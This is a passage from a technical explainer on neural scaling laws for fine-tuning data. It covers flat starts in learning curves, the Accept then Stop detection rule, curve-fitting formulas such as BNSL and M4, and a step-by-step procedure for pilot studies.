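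The loss curve of a next-token model still has a flat region, but it can be very short. In a one-level example with 128 possible tokens and 32 expansions per symbol, the loss begins at ln 128, about 4.85. The model needs about 4,100 examples to learn the first rules if the expansions are equally likely, but if a few expansions dominate, the loss starts to fall after about 128 examples, or one per possible token.

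This is consistent with the language-modelling curves of Hestness and colleagues, which show no plateau. A flat region lasting only a few examples per word would have ended well before their first measurement.

### Predicting the exponent from text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* applies a similar idea to real text. In this paper, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that words far apart are only weakly correlated, so a model needs a lot of data to detect the relationship between them. They measure two properties of a body of text:

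- The correlation between two tokens falls with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−δ).
- The uncertainty about the next token falls as a model takes more of the preceding text into account. With n tokens of context, the part that more context could still remove is roughly proportional to n^(−γ).

Sampling noise shrinks as D^(−1/2), where D is now the number of training tokens. A model can detect correlations at distance n once this noise is smaller than n^(−δ), which takes about n^(2δ) tokens. The longest useful context therefore grows as D^(1/(2δ)). Putting this length into the formula for the remaining uncertainty gives an excess loss proportional to

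D^(−γ/(2δ)).

Both γ and δ come from the text, so there is no exponent left to fit to the learning curve.

| Text | γ | δ | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText-103, Wikipedia articles | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on both datasets, and LLaMA-style models on TinyStories, and found slopes close to these predictions. This is the best test on real data of any theory in this group. The test covers contexts of up to a few tens of tokens, so it is less certain whether the formula holds for the much longer contexts and larger datasets of commercial models.

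The derivation describes how the total loss approaches its floor. It does not predict a flat start for that loss, and its power laws do not cover the point where a model leaves chance level. The low-data end is also the hardest to measure. A single batch must contain at least one full context, so models with long contexts were harder to train well on small datasets.

The theory does contain many small thresholds. With δ = 0.88, using context from twice as far back takes about 3.4 times as much data, and using context from ten times as far back takes about 58 times as much. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues checked this by measuring the loss separately for each context length. When they rescaled the amount of data by the predicted threshold and the loss by its predicted size, the curves fell on top of one another. The total loss can therefore decline smoothly even when learning involves a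 long series of thresholds.

### Is it literally a phase transition?

A threshold in the task counts as a phase transition in the physicist's sense only if the change keeps getting sharper as the system grows, as it does in the teacher–student problems.

The limit that makes a transition sharp can involve something other than the amount of data. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses plateaus over training time, where the loss stays level for many steps and then drops. In its theory, the loss changes smoothly for any nonzero initial weights, and the drops become perfectly sharp only as those weights approach zero.

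The Random Hierarchy Model probably fails the requirement, even though it has a well-defined threshold. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues measured how strongly a network's internal features still distinguished between synonyms. When they divided the number of examples by n_c·m^L, the curves for tasks of different sizes coincided. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart found the same for the test error in the Zipf version, after dividing by v·m^(L−1). On a logarithmic axis, dividing by a constant only shifts a curve sideways, so curves that coincide after the shift must have equally wide transitions. As the task grows, the transition moves to larger datasets but does not sharpen, so it is a crossover, at least over the sizes they tested.

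To apply the same test to fine-tuning, researchers must choose what counts as the size of the system. Task complexity is a better candidate than the number of model parameters, because the threshold for the 2022 reward models hardly changed with model size, whereas the critical number of examples in the teacher–student problems is proportional to the number of unknown weights. Researchers could invent artificial languages with increasing numbers of grammatical rules, fine-tune the same model to translate each one, and check whether the bend narrows on a logarithmic axis or only moves to the right.

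In natural datasets, a smooth overall loss curve can hide thresholds for individual words. Researchers could look for these thresholds in the translation data of Lin and colleagues by grouping the Chinese words by how often they occur in the fine-tuning data and plotting a loss curve for each group. If models need to see a word a certain number of times, words ten times rarer should start to improve at a dataset ten times as large, and the curves should line up when plotted against the number of occurrences. If the flat start comes from prior knowledge instead, the point where each curve bends should depend on how often its words appeared in pre-training.

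## Detecting the transition in measured curves

A pilot study usually gives five to ten noisy points. A few well-spaced points can often show whether the curve has begun to steepen. It is much harder to tell whether the slope has reached its final value, because the answer depends on the floor, which a pilot does not measure directly.

### Accept then Stop

Lin and colleagues designed a detection rule called Accept then Stop. Its purpose is to choose a model for fine-tuning without training every candidate on the full dataset. For each model, the rule starts from the largest training set the budget allows and works downwards:

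1. Fine-tune the model on that set and record the test loss.
2. Halve the set at random and fine-tune again, until there are three points.
3. Fit a straight line to log loss against log size, and calculate σ, the standard deviation of the points around the line.
4. Halve the set again and compare the new loss with the line's prediction. If they differ by more than 5σ, discard the new point and stop. Otherwise, accept it, refit the line and repeat this step.
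5. Extend the final line to the size of the full dataset to predict the loss there.

The rule assumes that the power phase is straight, so the first point off the line should belong to the pre-power phase. The halvings at most double the compute needed to train on the largest subset.

The earlier worked curve, which follows the rectified law with a floor of 1, shows how the rule behaves. Suppose a team has at most 12,800 examples and each measured loss is off by up to about half a per cent. In the table, σ is the root-mean-square distance from the line.

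| Training examples | True loss | Measured loss | Line's prediction | Difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,800 | 1.522 | 1.528 | – | – | Accept |
| 6,400 | 1.667 | 1.660 | – | – | Accept |
| 3,200 | 1.828 | 1.836 | – | – | Accept |
| 1,600 | 2.000 | 1.995 | 2.007 | 1.4σ | Accept |
| 800 | 2.172 | 2.160 | 2.187 | 3.1σ | Accept |
| 400 | 2.333 | 2.340 | 2.369 | 2.5σ | Accept |
| 200 | 2.478 | 2.470 | 2.565 | 6.5σ | Stop |

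The rule does not stop until it reaches 200 examples, although the true curve is steepest at 4,800 and flattens steadily below that. Each accepted point tilts the line towards the flat region and increases σ, which makes the next point easier to accept. Without noise, the rule would stop at 800.

Stopping earlier does not improve the forecast here. For 102,400 examples, the noisy run predicts a loss of 1.185 and the noise-free run predicts 1.158, while the true loss is 1.222. The curve gets shallower again as it nears its floor, so the steeper line from the noise-free run falls further below the true loss. For 819,200 examples, even the noisy run predicts 0.92, which is below the floor.

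### Why three points give a poor tolerance

A line has two constants, so three points leave only one independent measure of scatter. The three points may lie almost exactly on a line by chance, which makes σ tiny and the next point look like an outlier. If the true curve is straight and the noise is normally distributed, the fourth point fails the 5σ test 36 per cent of the time. Correcting σ for the two fitted constants lowers this rate to 22 per cent.

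These false-alarm rates do not depend on the amount of noise, because less noise shrinks both σ and the deviation. They do fall with more accepted points. With the uncorrected σ, a single test gives a false alarm about 15 per cent of the time after four points and 8 per cent after five.

On very clean data, the rule can stop at a curvature too small to matter. If a noise-free curve bends at a constant rate on log-log axes, its fourth point is always 7.1σ from the line, however slight the bend.

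On the published losses for GPT-2 on FLAN, the instruction-following task, the rule can stop at a good point or a bad one. Starting from 204,800 examples, it accepts the points down to 25,600 and stops at 12,800, where the loss is 5.7σ below the line. This is a sensible place to stop because the curve is nearly straight from 25,600 onwards. The forecast loss for 1,638,400 examples is 1.83, close to the measured 1.79.

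Starting from 1,638,400 examples, the rule stops at the fourth point, 204,800, which is still far from the flat region. The loss there is 10.7σ *above* the line because the curve becomes slightly shallower at the largest sizes. A flat start would put the point below the line. The rule tests only the size of the deviation, not its direction. Stopping only for points below the line would prevent this error.

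### How well the rule chooses models

Lin and colleagues tested the rule on their 30 models by correlating its predictions with the models' performance after training on the full data. They compared it with fitting the whole rectified law or the whole vanilla law to the same small subsets, and with ranking models by their loss on the largest available subset. The table shows the correlations, in per cent, when only 1/512 of the data was available.

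| Method | FLAN | WMT19 | Gigaword | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept then Stop | 45.6 | 61.5 | 91.0 | 66.0 |
| Rectified law | 36.8 | 61.5 | 78.5 | 58.9 |
| Vanilla law | 20.7 | 56.5 | 79.3 | 52.1 |
| Loss on the largest subset | 16.4 | 34.5 | 64.8 | 38.6 |

The straight line does better than the more realistic formula, and Lin and colleagues attribute this to the line's stability. If the full data means their largest training set, of 1,638,400 examples, then 1/512 of it is 3,200, and halving that down to 200 gives five points, which is very few for fitting the rectified law's four constants.

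With 30 models, a single correlation of 66 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 39 to 82 per cent. The comparison between methods is more reliable than this interval implies, because the averages cover three tasks and all the methods ranked the same models, but a lead of seven points is still modest.

Lin and colleagues say that Accept then Stop consistently beats both full fits, but their detailed results include exceptions. With 1/128 of the data, the rectified law has the higher correlation on FLAN (54.9 against 52.2 per cent) and on WMT19, the translation task (78.9 against 78.0). On FLAN, it also picks the best of the 30 models at every budget from 1/64 to 1/8 of the data, which Accept then Stop never does. On WMT19, however, Accept then Stop picks much better models than the rectified law.

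The rule does best on Gigaword, the headline-generation task, where no curve clearly starts flat, and worst on FLAN, where the curves bend latest. The rule's average correlation falls from 96 per cent with 1/8 of the data to 66 per cent with 1/512. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does worse when every point lies in the pre-power phase, and suggest that users can recognize this case by monitoring the residual errors.

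The residuals can mislead, however. For LaMini-GPT-1.5B on WMT19, starting from 3,200 examples, the rule accepts three points and stops at 400, where the loss is 17σ below the line. All three accepted points are in the flat region, so the rule has not found the transition, despite the large residual. The line predicts a loss of 1.87 at 1,638,400 examples, but the measured loss is 0.79. A stop shows that the curve bends near that point, but the curve can bend again at larger sizes.

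### Fitting the bend directly

Another approach is to fit a formula that includes the bend, such as the broken neural scaling law (BNSL), which has separate constants for the bend's location and sharpness. If the fitted location is well below the largest measured dataset size, and the formula accurately predicts points left out of the fit, the curve has probably left its flat region.

The formula can have any number of bends, so the user has to choose how many. Caballero and colleagues recommend holding out the few largest sizes from the points available for fitting, then choosing the number of bends that best predicts the held-out points. They suggest the same method for deciding whether to drop the smallest sizes. A sharp early bend can make the points before it useless for forecasting, although in some of their examples those points helped.

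"Broken Neural Scaling Laws" compares the broken neural scaling law (BNSL) with the formulas M1 to M4 on a public benchmark of learning curves. The BNSL gave the best extrapolation on 69 per cent of the 72 image tasks and 75 per cent of the 20 language tasks. The runner-up was best on 14 per cent and 10 per cent, respectively.

A sharp bend in a scaling curve can be hard to predict from results on smaller training sets. In an experiment with four-digit addition, researchers trained a one-layer transformer on 144 to 1,008 sums and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each size. The bend was at about 415 examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit included sizes of at least 720. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed points up to 415.

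More runs can reduce the amount of data needed beyond a sharp bend to detect it, but they cannot reveal the bend when all the measurements are well below it. A gradual bend starts to show at smaller dataset sizes.

M4 is less flexible but has a fixed starting loss, which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues set to chance level. This helps with detection because a flat stretch fits the start of the curve only if its loss is near chance. Among M1 to M4, M4 extrapolated best on more than 70 per cent of the image tasks. On translation, they fitted curves to results from up to 256 million sentence pairs and predicted the loss at 512 million, where M4's errors were between 1.0 and 3.0 per cent. Caballero and colleagues later obtained errors of 0.8 to 4.4 per cent for M4 on the same test.

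For a fine-tuned model, the natural starting value L0 is the zero-shot loss. However, M4 uses the logarithm of L0 − L, so it cannot include a point where the loss is above L0, and four of the 30 models had such a point on WMT19. On FLAN, mT5-large lost nearly 90 per cent of its zero-shot loss within 200 examples, so its zero-shot loss gives little information about the bend that follows. In both cases it is safer to fit L0 as a free constant.

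### The start or the end of learning

A curve is flat before the loss starts to fall and again once the loss reaches its floor. Lee and colleagues point out that a flat stretch can therefore mean that more data will hardly help, or that a steep fall is about to begin. A single best-fit curve predicts only one of these outcomes. Their method, NSL-PFN, instead gives a probability distribution for the loss at each larger dataset size.

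One method trains a transformer on 1.6 million artificial learning curves, built from segments of M3 (the translation formula) and M4 with added noise. Some of the curves join up to four segments, and some rise for a while. During training, the transformer receives the first part of each curve and learns to predict the rest. Given the measured points of a real curve, it then makes its forecast in one step, without fitting any formula.

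The artificial training curves determine which changes in shape the network learns to predict. Lee and colleagues considered breaks between falling segments too hard to predict, so they always cut a falling curve with several segments within its last one, and the network never had to predict a new break of this kind. A single M4 segment could be cut anywhere, including in its flat start. NSL-PFN can therefore represent a flat stretch followed by a fall, but mainly in the shapes that M4 can produce.

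The table shows the average errors that Lee and colleagues report, measured in the logarithm of the loss or error rate. An error of 0.03 is about 3 per cent. The last column covers 192 curves from ColPret, a large collection of language-model training results.

| Method | Image tasks | Language tasks | ColPret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law plus a floor (M2) | 0.082 | 0.037 | 0.055 |
| M4 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.041 |
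| BNSL | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.100 |
| NSL-PFN | 0.028 | 0.019 | 0.027 |

NSL-PFN has the lowest average error in every column, though M4 and the BNSL beat it on the translation curves. A flexible formula like the BNSL often forecasts slightly better than other methods but is sometimes much worse. The BNSL was best on most of the image tasks, but its average error is almost the same as M4's because a few of its forecasts were far off. On ColPret, its error is more than twice M4's.

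The stated probabilities are less reliable than the forecasts. Lee and colleagues measured calibration as the average squared gap between the stated confidence and how often the outcome fell within the range given for that confidence. This averaged 0.051 on images and 0.115 on language, or typical gaps of 23 and 34 percentage points. Curves with very few held-out points may explain some of the gap. On images, M4 with a standard Bayesian method scored slightly better, at 0.038, though its score varied widely between runs.

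These tests provide little evidence about flat starts. Their averages do not separate out curves whose visible part is flat, so they do not show how often any method mistakes the start of learning for the end. Most of the benchmark forecasts also reach no more than twice the largest fitted size, whereas a pilot study may need forecasts that reach ten or a hundred times further. Until someone tests the methods on flat starts at that range, the loss with no task data is the best guide to whether a flat stretch is the start or the end of the curve.

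### The floor

The same measurements can support opposite conclusions depending on the analysis, and the choice of floor has a particularly large effect. The table gives the local slope of the worked curve after subtracting four values for the floor, which is actually 1.0.

| Training examples | Nothing subtracted | 0.9 subtracted | 1.0 subtracted | 1.1 subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.12 | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.24 |
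| 25,000 | −0.11 | −0.32 | −0.40 | −0.53 |
| 100,000 | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.80 |

If no floor is subtracted from the loss, the curve seems to be past its steepest point. With 0.9 subtracted, it seems to have settled into a power law with an exponent of about 0.3, and with 1.1 subtracted, it is still steepening quickly. Only the correct floor, 1.0, gives a slope that approaches the true final value of −0.5. A 10 per cent error in the floor is enough to change the conclusion, so a claim that a curve has reached its power-law phase needs to be checked against a range of plausible floors.

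### Loss or accuracy

The choice of measure can hide or sharpen a bend in the curve. As in the ImageNet results, an error rate near chance can look flat on a logarithmic axis while the model is already learning. Plotting the model's advantage over guessing shows this early progress.

Accuracy can have the opposite effect when an answer has several parts. Suppose a model must get five digits right and its chance of getting each one right is independent of the others. As that chance rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3 to 33 to 77 per cent. A plot of only fully correct answers would show almost nothing at first and then a rapid rise, even if each digit had improved steadily. The cross-entropy per digit falls from 0.69 to 0.22 to 0.05, so it shows the early gains.

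The published tests on the benchmark's image tasks measure error rates, while Lin and colleagues measure cross-entropy. A formula that fits the bend well with one measure may therefore make it too sharp or too gradual with the other.

### The range of sizes

How a curve looks also depends on which part a team measures. The next table shows straight-line fits to three parts of GPT-2's FLAN curve, each covering a 16-fold range.

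| Training examples | Fitted exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 200 to 3,200 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| 3,200 to 51,200 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| 102,400 to 1,638,400 | 0.15 | 0.999 |

All three fits look good, and the fit in the flat region has a higher R² than the one in the middle. A high R² over a short range is therefore not evidence that a curve has reached its power phase. Extending the first line to 1,638,400 examples predicts a loss of 3.01, but the measured loss is 1.79.

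### Fit inside and outside the measured range

Even measurements over a wide range may not determine the exponent. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested a vision transformer, an image network built like a language model, on ImageNet with ten labelled images per class. They fitted a power law plus a floor to the measurements for up to 500 million pre-training images seen, counting repeats.

Exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 fitted these points almost equally well once the other constants were adjusted. An exponent of −0.24 gave the closest fit, but −0.40 gave the best predictions of measurements at one to two billion images.

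Halving the excess error takes about 18 times the data if the exponent is 0.24, and less than 6 times if it is 0.40. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a fitted law by its predictions outside the fitted range. The same applies to a fitted bend, because a small change in the assumed floor or final exponent can move the bend a long way with little effect on the fit.

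### A test with three well-spaced sizes

A team can check for steepening without fitting a formula by measuring the loss at three dataset sizes equally spaced on a logarithmic axis. As noted earlier, no sum of falling power laws can put the middle loss above the geometric mean of the other two, so a middle loss clearly above that mean is evidence of a flat start.

The test compares how far the middle loss is above the mean with how much of that gap could be noise. If each loss has a random error of s per cent, the gap has an error of about 1.2s per cent. The spacing of the sizes matters far more than their number, because for a steady bend the gap grows with the square of the logarithmic spacing while the noise stays the same.

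On the example curve with 0.5 per cent noise, training sizes of 200, 400 and 800 give a middle loss 0.6 per cent above the mean of the other two. The noise in this comparison is also 0.6 per cent, so the test can't distinguish the gap from noise. With sizes of 50, 400 and 3,200, the gap is 5 per cent, about eight times the noise. The wider spacing still needs only three training sizes, and about 2.6 times as many examples in total.

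A negative result is harder to interpret because the flat region may end below the smallest size, or the three sizes may straddle the steepest point so that the bends on either side cancel out. A positive result shows that the curve has started to steepen, but not that its slope has stopped changing.

### A procedure for a pilot study

These results suggest the following procedure for a team with a limited budget.

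1. **Measure the starting loss.** Score the model on the test set before any training on the task, and calculate the chance level. Zero has no place on a logarithmic axis, so draw both values as horizontal lines. A flat stretch just below the starting loss probably belongs to the start of the curve.
2. **Space the sizes widely.** Use steps of four or eight, starting from as few as 10 or 20 examples. For classification, keep the proportions of the classes the same in every subset, as Rosenfeld and colleagues did.
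3. **Retune at every size.** Search at least the learning rate, the batch size, the regularization and the number of passes through the data. Rosenfeld and colleagues deliberately kept all such settings fixed, because they wanted to predict large runs without a costly search. That is reasonable for forecasting one fixed recipe, but it cannot show whether a flat start comes from the data or from settings that suit only large datasets.
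4. **Repeat each size.** Train at least three times, with a new random subset and a new random seed each time, and calculate the spread. The spread may not include errors from tuning. In the data of Lin and colleagues, the loss of GPT-2-large on WMT19 rises from 2.740 to 2.764 when the data doubles from 400 to 800 examples, although repeated runs on FLAN with other models differed by only about 0.1 per cent or less. If a loss rises with more data, retune before interpreting it.
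5. **Plot the improvement as well as the loss.** If L0 − L grows by more than the noise from one size to the next, the model is learning, even if the loss looks flat. If it does not grow, check the training loss. A high training loss suggests failed optimization, and a low one suggests too little data or too little regularization.
6. **Apply the three-size test.** Treat the curve as steepening if the middle loss is above the geometric mean by at least three times the noise in the comparison. Then try other sets of sizes to see roughly where the steepening begins.
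7. **Fit several formulas and hide the largest sizes.** Include a power law with a floor, M4 and a one-bend BNSL if there are enough points. The hidden range should match the real forecast: to predict eight times beyond the pilot, fit only the sizes up to one eighth of its maximum. Repeat the fits with a range of plausible floors.
8. **Decide how much data to buy next.** If the formulas that pass the hidden-size check agree on the gain from more data, the team can use their forecast. If they disagree, or if every point is still close to the starting loss, the pilot cannot settle the question. The team can then collect about four times as much data, if the possible gain justifies the cost, and repeat the test before committing to the full dataset.
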